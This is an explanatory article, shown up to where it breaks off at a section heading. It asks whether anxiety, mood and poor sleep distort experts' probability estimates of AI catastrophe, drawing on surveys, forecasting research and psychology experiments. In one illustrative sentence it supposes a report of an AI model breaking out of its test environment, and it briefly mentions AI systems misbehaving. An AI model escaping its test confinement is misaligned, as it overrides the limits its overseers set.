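# How anxiety, mood and lack of sleep affect expert estimates of AI risk

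## What would it mean for an emotion or a bad night to distort a risk estimate?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) often put numbers on its dangers. A *risk estimate* is a stated probability that a given harm, such as an AI catastrophe, happens by a given date. A *timeline estimate* is a stated date, or a distribution over dates, for the arrival of some AI capability. "P(doom)" is an informal name for someone's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, though its exact meaning varies from survey to survey. Governments, funders and the press use these numbers when they decide how seriously to take the subject. People usually produce them by thinking about the question and answering, without using a formula.

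An expert estimating AI risk may be anxious, in low spirits or short of sleep. Psychologists have good evidence that feelings can alter judgment, but it is harder to say whether they alter estimates of AI risk. No known experiment has varied the mood or sleep of AI experts making these estimates, so the evidence has to come from studies of other people judging other things. We need to define "distort" before we can apply that evidence to AI.

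### The questions and the answers

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees before the event. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The median respondent also expected a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033, with AGI defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

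Most of these respondents had already decided that the risk was worth devoting their careers to. Other groups answer differently, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two of them. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question that named no date, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question before the event began, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

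Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the probability of a narrower event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Their median for 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the same panel's median year for AGI was 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. That is 17 years later than the summit's date, for a definition that leaves out physical work but sets a higher bar for other work.

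Two people who write down the same number may not mean the same thing by it. Some summit respondents refused to count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it. A stated 10% may also be a loose figure. Inside an AI laboratory, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026). If so, something other than evidence could probably shift it more easily. Researchers would have to distinguish any such shift from the effects of question wording and of who was surveyed, which already run to tens of percentage points.

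### When a change counts as a distortion

Suppose a researcher estimates the risk at 25% on Monday and 31% on Thursday. If she read worrying test results that a laboratory published on Wednesday, she may have learned something. If she read nothing new, thought of no new argument and slept only four hours, her estimate was distorted, meaning that it changed for reasons other than new evidence or arguments.

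Evidence has to include arguments, since noticing a hole in one's own reasoning is a perfectly good ground for a new number. It also has to include whatever a feeling leads someone to look up. An anxious researcher who reads three more papers and then moves to 31% has new evidence, and the anxiety only sent her to the library. (The case is murkier if it also made her pick the three gloomiest papers on the shelf. Each step of her updating might be fair and the sample still lopsided.)

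*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the distinction with a forecaster who estimates the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. With no information, she should say 25%. If she learns the result of the first toss, she should say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head, so her estimates should vary from round to round. If she instead hears the result of an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first toss, she still says 0% half the time and 50% half the time, averaging 25%. Nobody could distinguish her from the informed forecaster by her answers alone. A passing mood, if it affects an estimate at all, plausibly works like the unrelated coin, changing the number without having any connection to the event.

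Satopää and colleagues call this kind of variation noise. Bias is a consistent push in one direction. In the coin game it belongs to a forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and who therefore says 36% (0.6 × 0.6) when she has no information. The two add up in a simple way, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

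mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If a forecaster's estimates are 6 points too high on average, and her errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 8 points, her mean squared error is 6² + 8² = 36 + 64 = 100. Eliminating the variation would reduce this by 64, compared with 36 for eliminating the 6-point average error.

If a mood or a bad night changes an expert's estimate, the change is *occasion noise*, which is variation in one person's answers to the same question that comes from the occasion and not from new evidence. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, describe doctors and judges who decide differently in the morning and in the afternoon, or on a Monday and a Wednesday. *When noise influences decision making* (2021), an extract from the same book, cites software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, and whose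 two figures differed by 71% on average. Forensic handwriting examiners were more consistent in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*. When they examined the same samples again, they repeated 68% of their conclusions exactly and 92% to within one category.

The totals don't show how much of this inconsistency comes from feelings. In the newspaper essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) write that a judge's mood, fatigue and the weather have "modest but detectable effects" on sentencing. But experts would be inconsistent even without moods. In *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) model an expert who draws a handful of cues from memory or from the case each time and goes with the majority. If such an expert reaches the correct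 verdict with probability *P*, two verdicts on the same case conflict with probability 2*P*(1 − *P*), which is zero when the cues all point one way and one half when *P* is 0.5. The data fitted this model. Radiologists who saw the same mammograms again after three to nine months changed about one diagnosis in five, and they were most likely to change their diagnosis on images over which their colleagues disagreed.

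Experts disagree about AI catastrophe far more than radiologists do about most mammograms. If the finding carries over from yes-or-no diagnoses to probabilities, which nobody has shown, we should expect an AI expert's estimate to change a good deal from one occasion to the next, even when the expert is calm and rested. A change in an estimate is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that emotion affected it.

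A change in a person's forecast may not even be noise, because they may have learned something since the first one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. We can't tell from these figures which changes came from nine months of AI news and which from how people felt on the day.

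Whether a feeling produces noise or bias also depends on how many experts have it at once. One expert's bad mood adds noise, which in a large survey will roughly cancel against someone else's good mood. But if an event frightens half the field in the same week, and if fear raises estimates, many estimates will rise together. Averaging does not remove this *shared shift*, a change in emotional state that moves many experts' estimates in the same direction at the same time.

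### A scale for measuring shifts

Percentage points are a poor unit for measuring the move from 25% to 31%. A move from 1% to 7% is also six points, but it multiplies the estimated probability of catastrophe by seven. An estimate that starts at 1% also cannot fall by six points.

Log-odds avoid the trouble. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, or log-odds of −1.10. Add 0.3 and the result is −0.80, which converts back to 31%. Wherever one starts, adding 0.3 multiplies the odds by 1.35:

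| Starting estimate | Log-odds | After adding 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | 1.3% |
| 5% | −2.94 | 6.6% |
| 25% | −1.10 | 31% |
| 50% | 0 | 57% |

The shift of 0.3 is an example, not a measured effect, but it can be compared with how much people's estimates differ. On this scale, the middle half of the summit's answers, from 14% to 50%, spans about 1.8, so a shift of 0.3 would be a sixth of that range. The Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together to argue about AI risk and recorded estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 of 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. That gap is about 5.3, and a shift of 0.3 would be roughly an eighteenth of it. Such a shift would not move anyone from one camp to the other, though it could matter for a single adviser's number, or for a median if everyone shared it.

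### Feelings about the question and feelings about something else

An *incidental emotion* is a feeling whose cause has nothing to do with the question. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014) give the example of someone who is nervous about a speech while choosing between investments in *Emotion and Decision Making*, a review of 35 years of research. Such feelings often influence unrelated decisions, typically without the person noticing. An *integral emotion* comes from the thing being judged, like the fear of losing money when choosing an investment, or the fear of AI when estimating AI risk. Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues (2016) note in *The Arithmetic of Emotion* that research has found both kinds to influence judgments.

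By the definition above, a shift caused directly by an incidental emotion is always a distortion. Integral emotion is harder to classify. Lerner and colleagues regard it as a defensible input to a decision. They cite patients with damage to a brain region that links emotion to thought, who kept choosing the riskier of two financial options, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understood that the choice was bad. Fear can evidently help people avoid bad risks, but the same review also describes people who are afraid to fly and drive instead, which is more dangerous over the same distance.

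When an emotion distorts a probability estimate, the error is often double counting. Suppose a researcher reads about a model that broke out of its test environment, and she raises her estimate from 20% to 25% because of what the incident shows. The report also frightens her, and because of the fright she raises her estimate again, to 31%. She has now counted the same report twice. But if the fright made her realize that 25% was too low given what she had read, the second increase was not a mistake. The two cases look the same to an observer, and she may not be able to tell them apart herself. When a researcher lies awake worrying about AI, her worry is about the risk she is estimating, but her tiredness the next morning is not evidence about that risk.

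Psychologists also distinguish *state anxiety*, which a person feels at the moment, from *trait anxiety*, a lasting tendency to feel anxious. They usually measure both with the State–Trait Anxiety Inventory. *Are You Happy?* describes it as twenty items on how someone feels right now ("I feel calm", "I feel tensed") and twenty on how they usually feel, with each set scored from 20 to 80. *Association of depression symptoms and sleep quality with state-trait anxiety* states that people high in trait anxiety tend to see situations as threatening.

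State anxiety can differ between Monday and Thursday, so its effects can appear as occasion noise. Trait anxiety is present on both days, so if it raises an expert's estimates, it raises both, and asking her twice won't reveal the effect. Distortion in this case would be the difference between her estimate and the one she would have given on the same evidence with a calmer temperament.

### Judging a danger and disliking it

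In many experiments on anxiety, participants accept or refuse gambles but never estimate a probability. This measures *risk preference*, the willingness to take a gamble. For example, people might choose between £10 for certain and a gamble that pays £25 half the time and otherwise nothing. One person agrees that the chance of winning is 50% but refuses the gamble because she hates the thought of leaving with nothing. Another doesn't share that dislike but believes the chance is 35%, which makes the gamble worth £8.75 to him. Both take the £10, so the experimenter can't tell from their choices which of them misjudged the probability.

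In *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, anxious patients avoided risky gambles more than healthy people did, but the reason is unclear. One explanation the study offers is that they overestimated the probability of the bad outcome. Another is that they disliked uncertainty itself. Only the first would affect a risk estimate. Similarly, an expert who wants to halt AI development may estimate the risk at 2% and find that intolerable.

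Asking people directly for risk estimates can produce surprising results. *Stress Makes the Difference* used questionnaires about social encounters, and stressed participants gave lower risk estimates for these encounters than unstressed participants did. Socially anxious participants also gave lower estimates for the encounters but higher ones for their bad outcomes, so it would be only partly right to say that anxious people see more risk.

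### Why the outcome gives no check

In weather forecasting, comparing forecasts with outcomes would eventually reveal a persistent distortion. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on about 30 of them, her forecasts are well calibrated. If gloom had pushed those forecasts up to 40%, it would still have rained on only about 30 of the days, and her forecasts would have been too high.

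Human extinction before 2100 offers no such record because it is a single event. If it does not happen, that refutes neither an estimate of 25% nor one of 31%, and if it does, there may be nobody left to check the estimates. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Satopää and colleagues can separate bias from noise when forecasters judge many events, but they call the separation "difficult, arguably impossible" for a single one.

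In a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters, accuracy on short-run questions did not identify whose catastrophe estimate to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyzed the results after 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero.

Timeline estimates are easier to check, because some of the milestones arrive. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and its domain experts 8.6%. Both groups' estimates were too low, but we can't tell from the result why. A distorted estimate can also be more accurate than an undistorted one. A superforecaster who had said 15% only because she was excited would have been closer than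 most of her colleagues.

Researchers can still detect a shift in estimates without knowing the truth. Kahneman makes this point about noise. When several people answer the same problem, the spread of their answers is visible whatever the right answer is. An experimenter can likewise frighten a random half of a group with something irrelevant to the risk, then compare the two halves' estimates. A reliable difference between them is distortion, though it doesn't show which half came closer to the truth.

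Scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's estimates is a partial substitute for scoring them on outcomes. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this method on questions that could also be scored against outcomes. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those with ordinary outcome-based scoring. For catastrophe questions, the method can produce a score now instead of in 2100. But it would offer little protection against a shift that all the forecasters shared. If fear had raised everyone's estimate, the forecaster who correctly predicted the raised number would get the best score.

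## Do anxiety and fear raise probability estimates?

Anxiety and fear usually do raise probability estimates, though not by much. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have run many versions of the experiment described above, frightening some participants and not others. Frightened people tend to give higher probabilities for bad events, and so do people who are anxious by temperament. But the results vary a lot between studies, and psychologists have several explanations for them, which lead to different predictions about an expert estimating the risk from AI.

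### Higher estimates for unrelated dangers

In *Affect, Generalization and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Johnson and Tversky asked people to read a newspaper account of someone's death and then estimate how common various causes of death are. The readers gave higher estimates than people who had not read the account, and they did so for all the causes, including those unlike the one in the story. If they had simply learned something from the story, one about a fire should have raised their estimates for fires, and perhaps for other accidents, but not for cancer.

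A report of one death is hardly any evidence about how many people die that way, and it is no evidence about unrelated causes of death. So the rise in estimates was a distortion in the sense defined earlier. The most likely explanation is the feeling the story produced, since it is hard to see what else would connect a fire with cancer.

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Risk Perception*, Butler and Mathews (1987) tested whether real worry has the same effect as the mild, rather artificial upset of reading a sad story. They studied 57 undergraduates at Oxford University, where exams alone determined a student's grades. Of these students, 31 had an exam coming up in four weeks and the other 26 did not. Both groups answered a questionnaire at the start and again four weeks later, the day before the exam. It had 48 questions of the form "How likely is it that ...?", which the students answered on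 a nine-point scale. Half concerned good events and half bad ones. Many were about the exam, but others were about things like accidentally damaging a borrowed tape recorder. Every question came in two versions, one about the student and one about somebody else.

The candidates' state anxiety rose from 37 to 49 on the inventory's 20-to-80 scale, while the other students' stayed at about 35. The candidates' ratings of bad events also rose relative to the other group's. Twenty candidates answered a third time, a week after the exam, and both their anxiety and their ratings had fallen.

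In their summary, Butler and Mathews say that state anxiety went with a higher estimate of failing the exam, and trait anxiety with higher estimates of every kind of bad event that might happen to the student. The detailed results are less clear-cut, because the candidates' ratings rose for bad events in general, and the exam stood out only in a separate analysis of the answers from the day before it. In that analysis, the candidates rated bad exam outcomes for themselves as more likely than unrelated misfortunes, which the other students did not. The rise is also statistically weak. When Butler and Mathews tested it among the candidates alone, it was small enough to be due to chance.

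A student the day before an exam also knows more than she did a month earlier. If her revision has gone badly, she has good reason to raise her estimate of failing. Her revision has no bearing on the tape recorder, though, so the ratings of unrelated events are better evidence of distortion.

Students high in trait anxiety expected more bad events for themselves than other students did, but their ratings for another person, Sam, were much like everyone else's. In an earlier study by Butler and Mathews, patients with anxiety or depression rated bad events as more likely than healthy people did, especially when the events would happen to them. It isn't obvious what this implies for estimates of AI catastrophe, which would happen to the expert and to everyone else. Perhaps anxiety raises an expert's estimate more when she pictures her own children dying than when she extrapolates a curve, but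 nobody has tested this.

### The size of the effect

In their meta-analysis *The influence of fear on risk taking*, Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020) pooled 136 effect sizes from 50 articles, covering 68 independent samples and 9,544 participants. In some studies, researchers induced fear, for example with film clips, pictures, music or frightening memories. In others, they compared people who were already more or less anxious. Overall, fear correlated with taking fewer risks or seeing more risk (*r* = 0.22).

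This figure mixes risk preference with probability judgment. More than half of the effect sizes come from gambles and other risky choices. Wake and colleagues also give averages for narrower groups of results, which overlap:

| Type of result | Effect sizes | Mean *r* | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of likelihood | 43 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Risky choices | 73 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Experiments that induced fear (any task) | 52 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
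| Anxiety differences among healthy people (any task) | 65 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Anxiety patients compared with others (any task) | 19 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The number we would most like is the average for experiments that induced fear and then asked for a probability. The breakdown has no such row, but the mean of 0.17 for likelihood estimates and the mean of 0.15 for experiments are probably close to it. (The likelihood figure rises to 0.22 if each sample counts once, since some samples supplied several effect sizes.)

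A correlation of zero would mean that knowing how frightened someone is gives no help in guessing her estimate, and a correlation of 1 would mean that it gives the estimate exactly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in estimates that goes with fear. For 0.17 this is about 3%. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.15 means that the frightened group's average is about 0.3 standard deviations above the calm group's. If we picked one person at random from each group, the frightened one would give the higher estimate about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fear had no effect. (These 0.3 standard deviations are not the shift of 0.3 in log-odds that served as an example earlier. Turning one into the other requires knowing how widely the experts' estimates are spread, which is a matter for a later section.)

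So fear is a weak guide to any one person's estimate, though a shared shift of this size could still matter for a group.

The studies behind this average also differed widely, with effect sizes from −0.52, where fear went with much more risk taking, to 0.84. Wake and colleagues tested whether chance could explain this spread, using the statistic Q, which adds up the squared distances of the results from their average. If all the studies had measured the same effect and differed only by chance, Q would have been close to 135, but it was 1,211. By the usual formula, this means that nearly nine-tenths of the variation reflects real differences between the studies. *Stress Makes the Difference*, in which stressed participants gave lower risk estimates for social encounters, is therefore less unusual than it seems. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty*,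 a separate meta-analysis of choices, also describes the findings on fear and other emotions as mixed in direction and size.

Estimates of likelihood were more consistent than choices. Their standard deviation was 0.12, so if they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie between 0.05 and 0.29.

Wake and colleagues looked for factors that make the effect larger in some studies than in others, but found few. The effect was larger in patients with clinical anxiety and in choices with real money at stake. Neither applies to a typical expert answering a survey about AI. They also expected larger effects in studies that frightened people more, but the relationship was weak and could easily have been due to chance. This test is crude because the methods used to frighten people, such as film clips and painful memories, differ in more than how frightening they are. Still, the result gives no reason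 to assume that an expert who is twice as frightened will shift her estimate twice as far.

Journals prefer to publish positive results, which could make the average too high. Wake and colleagues calculated that it would take 10,264 studies with null results to make the overall effect statistically insignificant. They also found that most of the significant results had p-values much lower than the conventional limit of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance alone, and researchers who manipulate their data until they get a publishable result tend to get p-values just under the limit.

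These checks make it hard to believe that the true effect is zero, but they provide much less evidence about its size. If the true correlation for likelihood estimates were 0.10 and researchers had left their weaker results unpublished, the literature could pass both checks and still show an average of 0.17. The published average is probably somewhat too high.

### Treating a feeling as information

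One explanation is that people use their feelings as a shortcut for judging risk. When a person is asked how likely a bad event is, she notices how uneasy the thought of it makes her. But some of that unease may come from something else, such as a speech she has to give or a story she has just read. She can't easily tell the two sources apart, so she treats all of the unease as a sign of danger and gives a higher estimate.

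This would explain why Johnson and Tversky's readers raised their estimates for every cause of death, since they felt the same unease whichever cause they were considering. An experiment in *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception* also fits this explanation. Participants first did a stressful task unrelated to the risk in question. Their blood pressure rose, and they rated a risky situation as more stressful and saw more risk in it.

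If the explanation is right, people should lower their estimates once they realize that their anxiety comes from something unrelated to the risk. Gasper and Clore (1998) tested this in *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk*. In one of three experiments, they led participants to attribute their anxiety to a source irrelevant to the judgment. People low in trait anxiety then gave lower risk estimates, as predicted, but people high in trait anxiety did not.

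Another experiment suggests a reason. Attributing a feeling to an outside source reduced its influence only when the feeling was out of character. A calm person who suddenly feels anxious may readily accept that something unusual is causing it, while someone who often feels anxious is more likely to assume that the feeling tells her something about the risk. In the remaining experiment, Gasper and Clore got participants to assume that they should base the judgment on facts, not feelings. Attributing the feeling to an outside source then reduced its influence on both calm and anxious people.

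If this holds for experts, reminding an anxious researcher that she has a grant interview that afternoon won't be enough. She would also have to make a point of judging by the facts. However, the evidence comes from only three experiments, which don't seem to have been directly replicated. The closest support comes from *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, which reports four studies of sadness and anger. Two of them supported the idea that people treat emotions as information when they estimate likelihoods, but they did not test anxiety.

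### Remembering threatening cases

Anxiety may instead raise probability estimates through its effect on memory. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. If anxiety makes threatening events easier to recall, those events will seem more common and the person will give them higher probabilities. Events that come to mind easily can seem more probable even without any emotion. In research that Butler and Mathews cite, people rated an event as more probable after merely imagining it.

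Butler and Mathews used this idea to explain why state and trait anxiety had different effects. They suggested that people high in trait anxiety have a large, well-connected store of threatening memories, so worrying about one danger brings others to mind. People low in trait anxiety would have a smaller store, so on the eve of an exam they would mostly recall things about exams, and the estimates they raise would mostly be about failing.

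We can partly separate the effects of memory and feeling by looking at which estimates rise. Memories of exams should raise estimates about exams, whereas general unease should raise estimates of all bad events. By this test, Johnson and Tversky's result is evidence for an effect of feeling, and the analysis of answers from the day before the exam is evidence for an effect of memory.

Studies with hypnosis support the view that feelings themselves raise probability estimates. The psychologist Gordon Bower used hypnosis to make people unhappy, and they then gave higher probabilities for a range of disasters. In an unpublished 1984 study, Harrison used it to make 12 people happy, depressed or anxious. Some became anxious by imagining a forthcoming exam, but they did not raise their estimates for exam events any more than people who had become anxious or depressed in other ways. Butler and Mathews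 concluded that a real exam focuses people's thoughts on a particular danger in a way that hypnosis doesn't. They may be right, but the evidence is only one study with a real exam and another with 12 participants.

Feeling and memory could both raise probability estimates. An expert who is worried about AI may feel uneasy in general and also easily recall incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Those memories would mainly affect her estimate of AI risk.

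### Learning from bad news

Anxiety could also affect how people revise their estimates. Calm people seem to respond more to good news than to bad. Suppose someone thinks she has a 40% chance of being burgled and then reads that the average is 30%. She will typically revise her estimate by more than if she had started at 20%, even though both estimates are 10 points from the average. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, tested whether this asymmetry disappears when people feel threatened.

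Researchers falsely told 19 volunteers in London that they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic at the end of the session, on video and in front of judges. The volunteers saw the room where the judges would sit and got 30 seconds to work on six difficult maths problems. Another 16 volunteers had easy problems and expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Everyone then estimated their own chances of suffering 40 misfortunes, such as card fraud. After each estimate they saw the average risk for people like them, and at the end they estimated all 40 again.

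Garrett and colleagues calculated how closely the size of each volunteer's revisions matched the size of their initial errors, separately for good and bad news. In the calm group, the correlation was higher for good news. In the threatened group, the two correlations did not reliably differ, because the one for bad news was higher than in the calm group, while the one for good news was about the same. The speech was unrelated to risks such as card fraud, so this was an effect of incidental emotion.

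Garrett and colleagues then gave a similar task to 28 firefighters in Colorado, who did it online at the fire station between calls. The more anxious the firefighters were, the less they favoured good news over bad (*r* = −0.51). The pattern can therefore occur outside the laboratory, but something about a tense shift other than anxiety may have caused it.

The threatened volunteers in the laboratory study were clearly more anxious than the calm group, by their own account and by their skin conductance. But their first estimates, before they had seen any news, averaged 29.8%, compared with 31.1% in the calm group. If people simply take anxiety as a sign of danger, the threatened group's estimates should have been higher. A study of 35 people could easily miss an effect as small as the average in the meta-analysis, so this result neither supports that explanation nor rules it out.

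The effect on revisions is also less striking in percentage points. On average, calm volunteers revised their estimates by 4.2 points more after good news than after bad, and threatened volunteers by 2.6 points more. Individuals varied so much that the 1.6-point difference between the groups could easily be chance. The groups did differ reliably in how closely their revisions matched their errors.

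Anxiety could lead to a higher risk estimate by making a forecaster respond more strongly to worrying evidence, even if she doesn't treat the feeling itself as evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 20% and read two equally reliable reports, one pointing to 10% and the other to 30%. The calm forecaster lowers her estimate by six points after the reassuring report and raises it by four after the worrying one, so she ends at 18%. The anxious forecaster moves six points each way and ends at 20%. After many such pairs of reports, their estimates could be far apart.

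Other researchers have had trouble confirming that anxiety does this. The COVID-19 pandemic let them study a stronger threat than they could create in a laboratory. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 people in France who did a similar task during the pandemic with 58 who did it before or afterwards. The preference for good news faded during the pandemic and had returned by June 2022. It faded mainly because people responded less to good news. Any increase in their response to bad news was too small to distinguish from chance. Khalid and colleagues did not measure anxiety during the task. They also tested the pandemic groups online and everyone else in the laboratory, which may have contributed to the difference.

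Beron, Solovey and colleagues (2024) did measure anxiety in *Large environmental changes reduce valence-dependent belief updating*. A few weeks into Argentina's lockdown, they asked 388 people in Buenos Aires about facts such as the share of COVID cases that need intensive care. On average, participants responded equally to good and bad news, but the study had no comparison group from calmer times. State anxiety made no difference. People with high trait anxiety responded more to good news, the opposite of what we would expect from the firefighters' results.

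Two stress experiments also point the other way. In *Self-beneficial belief updating as a coping mechanism for stress-induced negative affect*, participants whose mood worsened most, or whose levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose most, later revised their beliefs more in their own favour. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, participants read worrying articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical. Most became more concerned, but concern rose less among those who had just been under stress, and larger rises in cortisol went with smaller increases in concern. This experiment is perhaps the closest to an expert reading an alarming report about AI after a stressful morning.

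A recent review, *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, finds similarly mixed results in the wider literature. Some studies indicate that anxious people learn at a different rate from others. Others suggest that they have trouble adjusting that rate when circumstances change, or that anxiety is unrelated to learning rate.

Psychologists have also disputed whether people revise their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Critics have claimed that this asymmetry is an artifact of how researchers measure it. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the critics' own methods were flawed. Burton and colleagues later reported a similar asymmetry for neutral events, where news is neither good nor bad, which would suggest that the task itself could be producing the effect. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update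 bias for neutral events*, collected new data and did not find that asymmetry. Both replies come from people who had helped to establish the original effect, but it has some independent support. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, confirmed that healthy people revise more after good news about misfortunes and that people with depression don't.

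A flaw in the task should affect both threatened and calm volunteers, so it would matter less when comparing the two groups. It could still matter somewhat, because the threatened volunteers had given lower first estimates for the events on which they later got good news. Garrett and colleagues adjusted for this, and the difference between the groups remained.

The evidence that anxiety changes how people learn from bad news is therefore weaker than the evidence that anxious people give higher estimates. We can't say with any confidence whether a frightened expert would revise her estimate more than a calm one after a worrying report.

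### When the fear is about the risk itself

Most of these experiments concern incidental emotion, and Wake and colleagues restricted their meta-analysis to it, but an expert's fear of AI is integral. Researchers often assume that the two kinds work alike, partly because incidental emotion is easier to study. It would be unethical, for instance, to make a patient more afraid of her own illness to test how fear affects her judgment.

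Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, tested the assumption with a meta-analysis of eight experiments on fear and anger, with 5,336 participants. They registered their plan in advance, which left them less room to pick the analysis with the most interesting result. They kept the emotion the same and varied only the question. Participants became afraid or angry about one threat, then judged either that threat (making the emotion integral) or a different one (making it incidental).

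Integral and incidental emotion did not always have the same effect. The difference was clearest for anger, which made people see the risk they were angry about as greater and other risks as smaller. Even when both kinds of emotion shifted risk perception in the same direction, integral emotion had the larger effect. Ferrer and Ellis call their evidence preliminary and advise against generalizing from one kind to the other.

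If the same is true of AI, the average correlation of 0.17 may understate how strongly fear of AI is associated with higher estimates of AI risk. But a larger effect wouldn't necessarily mean more distortion, because material that frightens people about a threat usually also informs them about it, as in the double-counting example. Comparing answers to two questions after the same material can't separate the effect of the fear from the effect of the information.

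It would also be hard to tell from a survey of experts whether fear raises their estimates. If the experts who fear AI most gave the highest estimates, fear might have raised those estimates, or the experts might be afraid because they had concluded on good evidence that extinction is likely. Researchers also couldn't use Gasper and Clore's method of pointing to an irrelevant source for the anxiety, because the source would be AI itself.

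### Whether anxiety could improve an estimate

A person's estimate may be both higher and more accurate when she is anxious than when she is calm. In the example of the two forecasters, the reports were equally reliable and pointed equally far in opposite directions, so the right response was to stay at 20%. The anxious forecaster did, but the calm one ended up too low because she gave the worrying report too little weight. Garrett and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to work this way because optimism is useful in safe surroundings but harmful in dangerous ones.

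Anxiety can help in this way only if a person's calm estimate is too low because they neglected bad news, and it is unclear whether this is true of AI experts. The experiments mostly asked people about misfortunes in their own lives, then showed them an average risk that was higher or lower than they had thought. Nobody can show an expert the true probability of an AI catastrophe. Experts may also disagree about what counts as good news, since a sudden advance in AI capabilities might delight one researcher and frighten another.

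The news also has to be a fair sample, because giving full weight to a lopsided one makes an estimate worse. And the anxiety has to remove the imbalance between responses to good and bad news without reversing it. The more anxious firefighters responded more to bad news, but in one analysis they also responded less to good news. A person who does both may just replace an optimistic bias with a pessimistic one. Garrett and colleagues warn that a prolonged sense of threat could build up pessimistic beliefs, which then make the world seem even more threatening. They suspect that something like this happens in depression.

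None of this applies if anxiety works by making people mistake a feeling for a fact. In that case, anxiety raises estimates regardless of the evidence and improves only those that were too low.

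## Do sadness, anger and good mood push estimates in different directions?

Sadness tends to raise estimates of bad events, as fear does, and happiness tends to lower them. The effect of anger is harder to predict. Some studies found that angry people see less risk than frightened people, and about as little as happy people do. But in a large recent replication, people prone to anger were more pessimistic than others about bad events, so they may also give higher estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

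### Two accounts

On the *valence account*, a feeling's effect on estimates depends on whether it is pleasant or unpleasant, so any bad mood makes bad events seem more likely and good events less likely, and any good mood does the reverse. Johnson and Tversky's findings fit this account, since a newspaper story about one death raised readers' estimates for every cause of death.

In 2000, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed an alternative, the *appraisal-tendency framework*. Each emotion comes with typical appraisals, or ways of interpreting a situation. A frightened person feels unsure what will happen and unable to control it, while an angry person feels sure about what has happened and able to do something about it. According to Lerner and Keltner, people carry these appraisals over to other questions until the problem behind the emotion goes away. Someone who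 feels sure and in control sees less risk, so anger should lower risk estimates even though it is unpleasant.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, sort four emotions this way:

| | Sure and in control | Unsure and not in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasant** | Happiness | Hope |
| **Unpleasant** | Anger | Fear |

The valence account groups emotions by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant, while the appraisal-tendency framework groups them by whether they come with certainty or uncertainty. Both predict that happiness lowers risk estimates and fear raises them. Their predictions differ for anger and hope, so studies of those two emotions can test one account against the other. Sadness is unpleasant and usually comes with uncertainty, so both accounts predict that it makes people rate bad events as more likely.

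### Happy and sad people

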